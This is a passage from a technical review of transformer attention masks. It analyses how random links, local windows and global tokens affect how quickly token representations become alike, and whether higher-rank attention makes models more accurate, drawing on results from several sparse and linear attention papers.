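Suppose every layer uses the same mask and every token gives equal weight to all the tokens it can attend to. The network has no value weights, skip connections or other components. Each layer then multiplies the slowest-fading difference between tokens by the second eigenvalue λ₂ of the attention matrix, so the number of layers that reduce it a thousandfold is

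$$L = \frac{\ln 1000}{-\ln|\lambda_2|} \approx \frac{6.91}{-\ln|\lambda_2|}.$$

Under full attention, every token receives the average of all 1,024 tokens, so a single layer is enough.

Now let each token attend to itself and 16 random tokens, with links that run both ways. In a large random graph with 16 links per node, adding up the linked values multiplies the slowest-fading difference by about 2√15, or 7.75. The token's own value adds 1, and averaging divides the total by 17:

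$$\lambda_2 \approx \frac{1+2\sqrt{15}}{17} \approx 0.51.$$

This gives L = 10.4, so the reduction takes 11 layers. If the links run only one way, as BigBird's random links do, √16 replaces 2√15. The eigenvalue is then about 0.29, and six layers are enough.

In a circular window of 17, each token attends to itself and eight neighbors on either side, and the two ends of the text are joined. The eigenvectors of this matrix are waves around the circle. Each layer multiplies a wave with k crests by

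$$\lambda(k) = \frac{\sin(17\pi k/1024)}{17\,\sin(\pi k/1024)}.$$

The wave with one crest, which is roughly a contrast between the two halves of the text, fades slowest. Each layer multiplies its amplitude by 0.99955, so reducing it a thousandfold takes about 15,300 layers.

The final case adds one global token that attends to every token and that every token attends to. Each ordinary token now averages over 18 tokens. The global token contributes the same amount to each average, so only the other 17 tokens can preserve differences. The second eigenvalue is 17/18 × 0.99955, or 0.944, so tokens stay apart for about 120 layers.

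| Each token attends to | Exact rank | Stable rank | Second eigenvalue | Layers for a thousandfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Itself and 16 random tokens | Almost always 1,024 | 60 | 0.51 | 11 |
| A window of 17 and one global token | 1,025 | 14 | 0.944 | 120 |
| A window of 17 | 1,024 | 60 | 0.99955 | 15,300 |

Neither stable rank nor exact rank explains this order. The window and the random links have the same stable rank (1,024/17) and practically the same exact rank, yet the window takes about 1,400 times as many layers to mix the tokens. Adding a global token to the window lowers its stable rank to 14, but this combination still mixes tokens more slowly than random links. Dong and colleagues expected random patterns to slow collapse because randomization tends to raise the rank. In this example, random links are slower than full attention because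 each token averages over only 17 tokens instead of 1,024. A window also averages over 17 tokens, without any randomness, and slows collapse far more.

The window is so slow because repeated local averaging spreads information along the text like a random walk. After 64 layers every token can influence every other, but the broadest difference between tokens has shrunk by only 3 percent. Doubling the text length quadruples the number of layers the window needs to shrink that difference by the same amount. The figures for random links and the global token hardly change with length.

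More global tokens speed up mixing further. With g global tokens, the factor is about 17/(17 + g), so it takes 16 of them to match the speed of 16 random links per token.

Under window attention, differences between neighboring tokens fade much sooner than differences between distant ones. If tokens alternate between two values, each layer shrinks the difference to 1/17 of its size, so three layers nearly remove it. For a wave that repeats every 64 tokens, this takes 59 layers. If the tokens start as unrelated random vectors, most of their differences are short-range, and 12 layers of window attention leave only about 12 percent of the token spread. A window can therefore make nearby tokens similar at ordinary depths while distant parts of the text stay distinct. Random links make both nearby and distant tokens similar, leaving less than 0.04 percent of the spread after 12 layers.

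### Designs that use random links to mix faster

Zaheer and colleagues based their case for BigBird's random links partly on random walks, in which a walker moves at each step to a randomly chosen linked token. With equal attention weights, the walker's transition probabilities are the entries of the attention matrix, so the walker's position stops depending on its starting point at the same rate as repeated averaging makes tokens alike. In a sparse random graph, the number of steps this takes grows only logarithmically with the number of nodes.

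BigBird's window is meant to capture the local structure of text. Zaheer and colleagues modeled the combination of window and random links on small-world networks, which have many local links and a few random shortcuts. The classic method for building these networks replaces some local links with random ones, but BigBird keeps all the local links because deleting scattered ones might be inefficient on current hardware. Adding random links to a window speeds up mixing, so BigBird is an odd example of a design that should delay collapse.

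Shirzad, Velingker and colleagues (2023), in *EXPHORMER*, applied the same idea to transformers whose tokens are the nodes of a graph. Their random links run both ways, as in the 1,024-token example. They link each node to the nodes just before and after it in several random permutations, so eight permutations give 16 links per node. They discard any random graph whose second eigenvalue is too large. They show that the remaining graphs approximate full attention and let every node influence every other within a logarithmic number of layers.

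Fast mixing did not help on every task. Removing the random links lowered the score for classifying image regions from 0.368 to 0.359, but it raised accuracy at classifying software from 92.1 to 94.0 percent. Shirzad and colleagues did not report how similar the node representations became.

*Diffuser* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2022) compares masks directly, using the eigenvalues of several attention patterns on 2,048 tokens and ignoring the learned weights. Random links and global tokens both gave a larger gap between the first and second eigenvalues than local windows, which means faster mixing. Links between individual random tokens also gave a larger gap than BigBird's links between whole blocks of neighboring tokens, because scattered links overlap less.

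Diffuser combines all three kinds of link and then speeds up mixing again within each layer. It applies the attention matrix A several times and adds some of the original values V back each time:

$$Z_{k+1} = (1-\alpha)AZ_k + \alpha V, \qquad Z_0 = V.$$

Feng and colleagues chose α = 0.1 and five repetitions. With the random links of the 1,024-token example, one layer with these settings would multiply the slowest-shrinking difference between tokens by 0.20 instead of 0.51. The links need not be random. Replacing them with evenly spaced links barely changed the average score on a set of long-input tasks (57.1 instead of 57.3), while removing the random links lowered it to 55.7.

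Random links can also mix slowly if they stay within groups of similar tokens. In *NearFormer*, Parviz, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) warn that adding links indiscriminately to a graph may speed up global mixing as it improves communication. Their method links each node to a few randomly chosen nodes with similar features. They prove that the second eigenvalue is at least 1 − 2Φ, where Φ is the share of links that lead out of the smaller side when the graph is divided in two. If 1 percent of the links cross between two equal groups, this lower bound is 0.98, as in the earlier example of a text in two halves. The difference between the groups then takes at least 342 layers to shrink a thousandfold, even if the links within each group are random.

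The four masks fall in the same order in a calculation from *Support Topology and Gradient Mixing in Sinkhorn Layers* (Forde, 2026) of how training gradients spread through Sinkhorn normalization, which also involves repeated averaging over a mask. For 32 tokens with nearly equal scores, Forde computed the largest share of a difference that can survive three steps. This share was practically zero for a dense mask, 28 percent for five random links per token, 64 percent for a local window with two global tokens, and 97 percent for the window alone.

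### Stochastic Attention

*Stochastic Attention* (Jin and Sui, 2026) draws new random links between tokens in every layer. It shuffles the tokens with a random permutation, applies window attention to the shuffled list, and restores the original order. This computes the same number of scores as ordinary window attention. The idea comes from the fruit fly brain, where only about 0.02 percent of the possible pairs among 130,000 neurons are connected, yet the average path between two neurons has 4.4 steps. *Vision Big Bird* (2023) had already used random shuffling before window attention for images.

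For n tokens and a window of w, any two tokens land in the same window with probability (w − 1)/(n − 1). If a token is linked to r tokens after some number of layers, the expected number after one more layer is at least

$$n - (n-r)\left(\frac{n-w}{n-1}\right)^{r}.$$

The chance that a token not yet linked shares no window with any of the r tokens is at most the fraction raised to the power r. With 1,024 tokens and a window of 17, the reach is 17 tokens after one layer, about 250 after two and about 1,010 after three, compared with 17, 33 and 49 for an ordinary window. For n tokens and a window of w, the number of layers needed to cover the whole text therefore grows with log n/log w instead of n/w.

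Jin and Sui point out that a single shuffled layer has the same eigenvalues as an ordinary window, since shuffling only relabels the tokens. If every layer used the same permutation, the slowest difference to fade would still take 15,300 layers. Using a new permutation in each layer shortens this because a difference that varies slowly along one ordering looks like noise along the next, and a window quickly averages out noise.

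Jin and Sui infer fast mixing from the growth in reach. That is not enough by itself, because an ordinary window also reaches the whole text long before the tokens become alike. Their formula for the variance of a random sample gives a more direct argument. With equal weights, each output is the mean of 17 randomly chosen tokens, so the share of the variance that remains after one layer is

$$\frac{1}{17}\cdot\frac{1024-17}{1024-1} \approx 0.058.$$

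The token spread is proportional to the square root of the variance, so it falls to about 24 percent of its previous size in each layer and to less than a thousandth of its original size after five layers. New random links in every layer thus make tokens alike about twice as fast as fixed links do.

This calculation assumes no causal mask. In a language model, a token can attend only to the members of its shuffled window that come earlier in the text, so the mask removes about half of them on average.

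Jin and Sui trained four 24-layer language models on about 15 billion tokens. The texts were 2,048 tokens long, and the attention windows covered 256 tokens. The combined model computes both kinds of attention in every layer and adds the results, with a learned gate on each. It has 385 million parameters, and the other three models have 360 million each.

| Attention | WikiText perplexity (lower is better) | Average accuracy on other tests |
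|---|---|---|
| Full | 51.34 | 34.9 percent |
| Local window | 57.05 | 35.1 percent |
| Stochastic | 75.83 | 34.3 percent |
| Stochastic and local window | 51.98 | 35.9 percent |

A model with only random links predicted text much worse than one with only a local window, but a model with both did almost as well as one with full attention. With random links alone, a token could attend directly to the one just before it only about one time in eight. Losing nearby words is enough to harm prediction, so the poor result doesn't show that the token representations had collapsed.

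Tests of BERT also show that performance is a poor substitute for measuring token spread. When Zaheer and colleagues trained BERT-like models on 512 tokens, models with only random links predicted hidden words better than models with only a window (60.1 against 58.3), whereas Jin and Sui's language models ranked the other way. *Breaking BERT* (Brahma, Zablotskaia and Mimno, 2022) found that links to neighboring tokens mattered most on three language tasks. The two BERT results favor different links, so differences in mixing speed can't explain both.

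Jin and Sui also changed the attention in Qwen3-8B without retraining it. With a window of 128, stochastic attention reached an average accuracy of 70.9 percent, compared with 62.2 for local-window attention and 71.5 for full attention. The new masks applied only while the model processed the prompt, and each result comes from one random seed. The high accuracy suggests that fast mixing did not make the tokens indistinguishable. But many of the test questions are short, so a window of 128 may have covered much of the text.

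### Peaked weights can change the order

Trained attention usually spreads its weight less evenly than in the 1,024-token example. If every token gives 99 percent of its weight to itself and spreads the rest over all tokens, full attention needs 688 layers for the thousandfold reduction, compared with 11 for random links with equal weights. Random links would need about 1,300 layers if they also had 99 percent self-weight. Full attention can therefore keep tokens apart for longer than random links, but only if its weights are more concentrated.

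A random mask may prevent attention from concentrating on a few tokens. Suppose a trained head gives most of its weight to one relevant token. A mask with 16 random links includes that token only 1.6 percent of the time. When the mask leaves it out, the softmax divides the weight among the remaining tokens, probably more evenly. Replacing trained full attention with random links could therefore speed up mixing instead of slowing it.

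The effect of a global token depends even more on the learned weights. If every other token gives the global token only 0.1 percent of its weight, the window in the example needs about 4,800 layers instead of 120. If they all give it half, ten layers are enough, about the same as for random links. Forde found a similar effect with six tokens, a local window and a global token. With equal scores, at most 54 percent of a difference between tokens could survive one step. When strongly uneven scores drew weight away from the global token, that maximum rose to more than 99.9 percent.

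*Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) compares attention patterns ranging from uniform averaging to each token attending only to itself. It models tokens as a common vector plus random noise and calculates their expected similarity after one attention step. This similarity depends on the matrix that combines the value and output weights as well as on the attention pattern, so denser attention does not always make the tokens more alike.

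### Evidence from trained networks

A literature search found no measurement of token spread under random masks in a trained model. Wu and colleagues compared full, causal and window masks in BERT, but not random ones. The studies of BigBird, Exphormer, Diffuser and Stochastic Attention reported performance rather than token spread.

The closest measurement is of learned sparsity, not random sparsity. *MultiMax* (2024) replaces the softmax in image classifiers with a function that can give irrelevant tokens much less weight. Image patches grew more similar with depth throughout training under ordinary softmax, but under MultiMax their similarity in the deeper layers settled at a much lower level. This supports the idea that concentrating attention on relevant tokens keeps representations distinct. The result may not carry over to a random mask, which removes tokens regardless of their relevance.

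Skip connections would also narrow the differences between masks. Suppose each layer adds a tenth of the attention output to its input (v = 0.1 in the earlier formula). After 12 layers in the 1,024-token example, the difference between tokens that shrinks most slowly would keep 32 percent of its original size under full attention with equal weights, 58 percent with fixed random links and more than 99.9 percent with a local window. These sizes are measured relative to what the tokens have in common.

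## Does higher rank make a better model?

Models with higher-rank attention are often more accurate, but the comparisons that show this don't change rank alone. Higher-rank attention also tends to have sharper weights, a longer reach or more memory, and each of these can improve a model by itself. Two variants of linear attention are counterexamples, because in image models they had low-rank outputs but were more accurate than softmax attention.

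### Rank, accuracy and sharpness

*Integral Transformer* reports one of the clearest links between rank and accuracy. The model's attention layers compute several sets of query-key scores, average them, then apply the softmax. The table compares this design with ordinary softmax attention, the Differential Transformer, and Cog Attention, which allows negative weights, all at 125 million parameters.

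| Attention | Average accuracy on eight tests | Texts with higher rank than softmax (last layer) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 39.8 percent | |
| Cog Attention | 40.3 percent | 58 percent |
| Differential | 40.5 percent | 59 percent |
| Integral | 41.2 percent | 69 percent |

The order was the same at 1.2 billion parameters, where softmax reached 47.2 percent, the Differential Transformer 47.6 and the Integral Transformer 48.9. But the alternatives also spread attention more evenly than softmax, and the Differential and Integral models gave less weight to special tokens and punctuation. Any of these changes could explain the gains.

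A small calculation shows how closely rank can depend on sharpness. Suppose 1,024 tokens form 512 pairs, and each token has a score of β for itself and its partner and 0 for all other tokens.

| β | Weight inside the pair | Exact rank | Stable rank | What approximates it well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 percent | 512 | 1.006 | A uniform average |
| 6.93 | 67 percent | 512 | 228 | The pair weights plus a uniform average |
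| 12 | 99.7 percent | 512 | 509 | The pair weights alone |

Raising β makes the stable rank about 500 times higher but doesn't change the exact rank. If a task requires each token to find its partner, a model with a high stable rank will do better, but only because its attention weights are sharp.

### Peaked and diffuse attention

The same example shows why low-rank approximation suits diffuse attention and sparse approximation suits peaked attention. In *Scatterbrain*, Chen, Dao and colleagues (2021) tested a four-layer transformer trained to classify film reviews and found that sparse approximations were more accurate when the attention weights had low entropy (peaked), and low-rank ones when the entropy was high (diffuse). At intermediate entropy, using the sum of a sparse and a low-rank matrix reduced the error by up to 95 percent.

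They also proved a version of this for n tokens in many small clusters, with β again multiplying the scores. For small β, a matrix of very low rank is accurate enough. Once β is a large enough multiple of log n, a sparse matrix with about n entries is accurate enough. When β is close to log n, a sparse matrix or a low-rank matrix alone needs on the order of n² numbers, but the sum of one of each needs only slightly more than n.

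Scatterbrain, their method, starts with Performer's random features, which estimate large weights poorly. It then uses hashing to find pairs of similar queries and keys, and stores a correction for each pair it finds:

$$S_{ij} = e^{q_i^\top k_j} - \phi(q_i)^\top\phi(k_j).$$

If the true exponentiated score is 9.5 and Performer's estimate is 6, adding a correction of 3.5 makes the result exact. Adding sparse attention to Performer without this correction would count the pair twice and give 15.5. The corrected estimate remains unbiased, and its variance falls in proportion to the chance that hashing finds the pair, so if hashing finds 80 percent of such pairs, a fifth of the variance remains.

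Chen and colleagues first replaced the attention in a trained image classifier without retraining it. They then trained models from scratch on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and on Long Range Arena, a set of classification tasks with long inputs. In these runs, each approximation could use one eighth of the computation of full attention.

| Attention | Image accuracy | WikiText-103 perplexity (lower is better) | Long Range Arena average |
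|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 81.7 percent | 25.3 | 59.6 percent |
| Sparse, by hashing | 79.8 percent | 27.7 | 53.9 percent |
| Low-rank, Performer | 80.1 percent | 66 | 57.1 percent |
| Scatterbrain | 80.7 percent | 26.7 | 59.4 percent |

The results on individual tasks partly fit the distinction between peaked and diffuse attention. Performer classified film reviews more accurately than the sparse method (62.4 against 58.1 percent), while the sparse method was slightly better at evaluating nested lists of numbers (36.9 against 35.8 percent).

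Neither rank nor approximation error explains the language modeling results. Under a causal mask, Performer's attention matrix has full exact rank, yet its perplexity was by far the worst because its training was unstable. The sparse method approximated full attention less accurately than Performer during training but predicted text much better.

### Where the rank comes from in a video model

Peaked and diffuse weights can also occur together in one attention matrix. In *SLA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined Wan2.1, a video generation model that processes about 30,000 tokens at a time. In a matrix they sampled, the largest 8 percent of the weights had a stable rank close to that of the whole matrix, while the other 92 percent had a very low stable rank.

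But preserving the rank was not enough to preserve the output. Computing only the largest 8.1 percent of the weights changed the output by about 33 percent, while dropping the smallest 45 percent changed it by less than 3 percent. The many medium-sized weights add little to the rank, but together they make up a substantial part of each average.

Their method, Sparse-Linear Attention (SLA), therefore treats three groups of weights differently:

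- It averages the queries and keys in blocks of 64 tokens and computes attention between the blocks, which gives a rough estimate of where the large weights are.
- For each block of queries, it computes exact attention for the top 5 percent of key blocks and skips the bottom 10 percent.
- It applies linear attention to the remaining 85 percent, passes the result through a learned projection, and adds it to the exact part.

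After 2,000 steps of further training, SLA matched full attention on most measures of video quality with about one twentieth of the attention computation. Attention time fell from 97 to 11 seconds per video, and total time fell by a factor of 2.2.

| Attention | Blocks computed exactly | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 100 percent | 76.8 |
| SLA | 5 percent | 77.0 |
| Sparse part alone | 15 percent | 64.0 |
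| Sparse and linear attention, simply added | 10 percent | 29.7 |
| Linear attention alone | None | 0.04 |

The failure of linear attention alone fits the view that video needs high-rank attention, but rank makes it harder to explain the poor result from the simple sum of sparse and linear attention. Adding a low-rank matrix to a sparse one doesn't normally lower its exact rank, yet the sum scored less than half as much as the sparse part alone. The sum computed fewer blocks exactly, but SLA succeeded with even fewer. Zhang and colleagues describe the linear part of SLA as a learned compensation, not an approximation of the missing weights, so its success depends on how training combines the two parts.

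### When sparse plus low-rank attention has full rank

Heidari and colleagues worked out how much exact rank a low-rank matrix adds to a sparse one. Let S be a sparse n by n matrix whose largest matching has ν entries, and let BA be a matrix of rank r. If the entries are generic, meaning that they satisfy no special equations, then

$$\text{rank}(S + BA) = \min(n,\; \nu + r).$$

Each matched entry adds one to the rank, and each dimension of the low-rank matrix adds one more until the rank is full. In the earlier four-token mask with a global token but no other diagonal entries, the largest matching had two entries, so adding a generic matrix of rank 2 raises the rank to 4.

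The next step in the proof is to find how likely hashing is to leave a large enough matching. By Kőnig's theorem, the sum falls short of full rank only if some group of queries has no links to some group of keys, and the two groups together have at least n + r + 1 members. In the four-token mask, three queries have no links to three keys. With r = 2, these six members are one fewer than the seven needed to prevent full rank.

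If hashing links query i to key j with probability q_ij, independently of other pairs, the chance that a group of queries has no links to a group of keys is at most exp(−Λ), where Λ is the sum of q_ij over all pairs between the two groups. Summing this bound over all sufficiently large groups gives an upper limit on the probability that the matrix lacks full rank. The limit is small when every large group of queries is likely to have many links to every large group of keys.

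In ELSAA itself, the sparse and low-rank parts depend on the same queries and keys, so the assumptions of independence and generic entries are idealizations. ELSAA also doesn't need the low-rank part to reach full rank. The version without a causal mask sorts queries and keys into equal blocks and computes every weight within a block. These blocks contain a complete matching between queries and keys, so the sparse part alone has full exact rank for almost all inputs. If the low-rank part improves the results, it must do so by some means other than raising the exact rank.

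ELSAA's low-rank part is RACE, which summarizes the keys and values in soft hash buckets. ELSAA scales down the sparse output according to its estimated share of the total attention, and learned gates set how much each part contributes. To test retrieval, Heidari and colleagues trained models on texts of 1,024 tokens to recall a value hidden at a random position, then varied the text length.

| Attention | 512 tokens | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 65,536 |
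|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | Out of memory |
| ELSAA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84.2% |
| Sparse part alone | 24.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Low-rank part alone (RACE) | 11.0% | 100% | 52.0% | 6.4% | 2.2% |
| Performer | 19.2% | 100% | 87.6% | 87.4% | 83.4% |

The gap between 100 and 2.2 percent is doubtful evidence for high rank, because Performer and RACE both compress the whole text into a fixed number of features, yet their accuracy at 65,536 tokens differs by 81 points. ELSAA was trained on shorter texts, and at this length its low-rank part probably added a misleading summary to the exact result. At 512 tokens, the same part seems to have helped when the sparse part failed.

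RACE, the low-rank part of ELSAA, did better than the sparse part on a task with diffuse evidence. When classifying 32,000-token scientific papers by subject, RACE alone reached 95.1 percent, ELSAA 93.9 and the sparse part alone 84.9. On flower photographs split into about 16,000 tokens, ELSAA reached 42.5 percent, the sparse part 37.3 and RACE 35.5. Full attention scored 48.1 percent on the flowers but only 70.1 on the papers. It fitted even the training papers poorly, so its low score there may reflect trouble in training. With a causal mask, full attention reached 88.0 percent on the papers and ELSAA 88.9.

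### Sliding windows against linear attention

*Sliding-Window Beats Linear Attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, 2026) compared sliding-window and linear attention in trained language models with 1.3 to 72 billion parameters. Other researchers had converted these models to linear attention by training them further on 20 million to 100 billion tokens. The sliding-window versions needed no further training, only a new mask that let each token attend to the first four tokens of the text and the most recent ones. Trained transformers put a large share of their attention on the first few tokens, even when those carry little meaning, and plain windows fail badly once those tokens fall outside them.

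On six tests of knowledge and reasoning, limiting attention to a window of 64 tokens kept 99.0 percent of the original models' average score. The best conversion to linear attention, QRWKV6, kept 99.1 percent, and another, LoLCATs, kept 97.5 percent. The window had the highest average for nine of eleven models. One of those nine results, for QwQ-32B, is doubtful because the window's scores are identical to the original model's on all six tests.

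Longer tasks separated the methods more clearly:

| Test | Original model | Full attention | Window | Best linear version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75.6 | 41.7 (512 tokens) | 29.6 |
| Hidden fact in 4,096 tokens | Llama-3.1-8B | 99.8 | 19.6 (256 tokens) | 2.2 |
| Retrieval and tracing (RULER) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 98.6 | 22.7 (512 tokens) | 10.9 |
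| Reasoning over 8,000 tokens (BABILong) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.2 | 43.6 (512 tokens) | 48.4 |

The window needs to be large enough for the task. With a 64-token window, the Qwen model solved none of the mathematics problems. Linear attention also scored higher than the window in some comparisons, including the last one in the table. On LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, the linear version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 27.3 and the 512-token window scored 17.4.

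Exact rank cannot explain these differences, because causal windows and causal kernel attention with positive features both have full exact rank. The window's advantage cannot come from access to more text, since linear attention can in principle use the entire text. Memory does not seem to be the reason either, because windows shorter than 512 tokens needed about as much memory as linear attention or less.

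A likelier explanation is that the window computes exact, sharp attention weights for nearby tokens and leaves the model's trained parameters unchanged. A converted model has to learn a new kind of attention with far less training than the original received. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues note that linear models may need training from scratch or extensive conversion to show their benefits. Their comparison is therefore better evidence about converting existing models than about the two families in general.

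How far attention reaches still matters when both methods compute exact weights. In Jin and Sui's test of Qwen3-8B, randomly shuffled windows were more accurate than local windows of the same size, though the two patterns have the same stable rank when their weights are equal.

### Mixed layers in current models

Many recent models combine some layers of full attention with layers that need less computation. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, trained small models in which every other layer used full attention. The remaining layers used a sliding window of 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens, or one of three recurrent methods: Lightning Attention, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet.

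All six designs predicted ordinary text about as well as a model with only full attention. They differed on long texts early in training, but further training closed most of the gap. With equal weights over 16,384 tokens, the stable rank can reach about 132 for a causal window of 128, but only about 15 for a window of 2,048. A large difference in the stable rank of half the layers therefore seems to matter little when the other half use full attention.

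Qiao and colleagues then limited how much earlier text the layers of a trained model could use. Restricting the full-attention layers to about 2,048 tokens made predictions on long texts much worse in every design. The same limit on the efficient layers had little effect, even for recurrent layers that could in principle retain information from the whole text. Larger windows also slowed learning, probably because when nearby text provides most of the necessary information, training does less to develop long-range retrieval in the full-attention layers.

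These tests suggest that direct access to distant tokens in some layers matters more than which approximation the other layers use. The models had at most 104 million parameters, excluding word embeddings, but a larger-scale check of the 128-token window matched the predicted results.

Two technical reports from 2026 give the same ratio of cheap to full-attention layers:

- *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with three layers of Kimi Delta Attention for every layer of full attention. This is a version of Gated DeltaNet in which each row of the state has its own rate of decay. In trials with models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, replacing Gated DeltaNet with it lowered the loss by about 0.02.
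- *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes Hybrid KSA, which has three layers of summary-based attention for every full-attention layer.

*On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) also uses this ratio to convert Qwen3 models. It replaces three quarters of their attention layers with linear attention, leaving 9 of the 36 layers in the 8-billion-parameter version unchanged.

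Other developers use sparse attention instead of linear attention. According to *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report*, Gemma 3 and MiMo-V2-Flash alternate local and global attention, while Kimi Linear combines Kimi Delta Attention with a memory-saving form of full attention. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has no full-attention layers. Developers choose among these designs mainly for their efficiency and accuracy on long texts, so the designs' popularity is not evidence about whether higher rank makes a better model.

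### Better models with more similar tokens

Some changes improve a model while making its token representations more alike. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (Zhang and Papyan, 2026) replaces the attention matrix P in some heads with I − P, where I is the identity matrix. For each token, a Laplacian head returns the token's own value minus the average that an ordinary head would return.

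With a skip connection, this can push tokens apart or pull them together, depending on the sign of the value weights. Take uniform attention, and let a number v stand in for the value weights. The layer computes

$$X + v\,(I-P)X.$$

This leaves the mean of the tokens unchanged and multiplies their differences by 1 + v. With v = −0.5, one layer halves the differences. An ordinary head with v = 0.5 leaves the differences unchanged but makes the mean 1.5 times larger, so their size relative to the mean falls to 67 percent of what it was.

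In this example, the higher-rank matrix brings the tokens together faster. For 1,024 tokens, uniform attention has rank 1, while I − P has exact and stable rank 1,023. The rank of a head's matrix therefore doesn't indicate whether tokens come together faster or slower once skip connections and value weights are included.

Laplacian heads add no parameters. Zhang and Papyan trained models with and without them in the same way, using at least three random starts for each. In an image classifier with 12 heads per layer, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 81.5 percent to 82.7 with three Laplacian heads and 82.3 with all twelve. In language models of 135 million to 1.45 billion parameters, replacing all the heads with Laplacian ones gave the best predictions. The largest model improved from 0.685 to 0.679 bits per byte.

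The tokens of the improved models were more alike or varied in fewer directions. In the image classifiers with more Laplacian heads, the average cosine similarity between patches rose more steeply with depth. In the largest language models, fewer directions accounted for 99 percent of the variation within a text.

Whether this helps depends on the task. In image classification, all the patches of an image share one label, so making them similar does little harm. In text, different tokens usually have different next words. Laplacian heads brought tokens that precede the same word closer together and moved these groups further apart.

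More Laplacian heads did not always improve image segmentation, which needs a separate label for each part of an image. In a model with six heads per layer, the segmentation score rose from 30.3 to 32.1 when three of the heads were Laplacian. With all six Laplacian, the score was 30.0, no better than the original model's given the variation between runs.

These experiments come closer than most to a controlled comparison, but they don't isolate the effect of similarity or rank. A Laplacian head can respond directly to how a token differs from its surroundings, which may improve the model regardless of how similar the tokens become. The results do show that greater similarity need not make a model worse.

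Song and Chen (2026), in *One Token, Many Lessons*, combined the two families by adding a sliding window of four tokens to two linear-attention models, in place of the short convolution that normally mixes neighboring tokens. The keys and values that neighboring tokens write to the state became more similar. In the last layer of a 340-million-parameter model with Kimi Delta Attention, the average distance between them fell from 1.24 to 0.69. The modified models also did better on several benchmarks, possibly because similar updates in a row strengthen the same association in the state.
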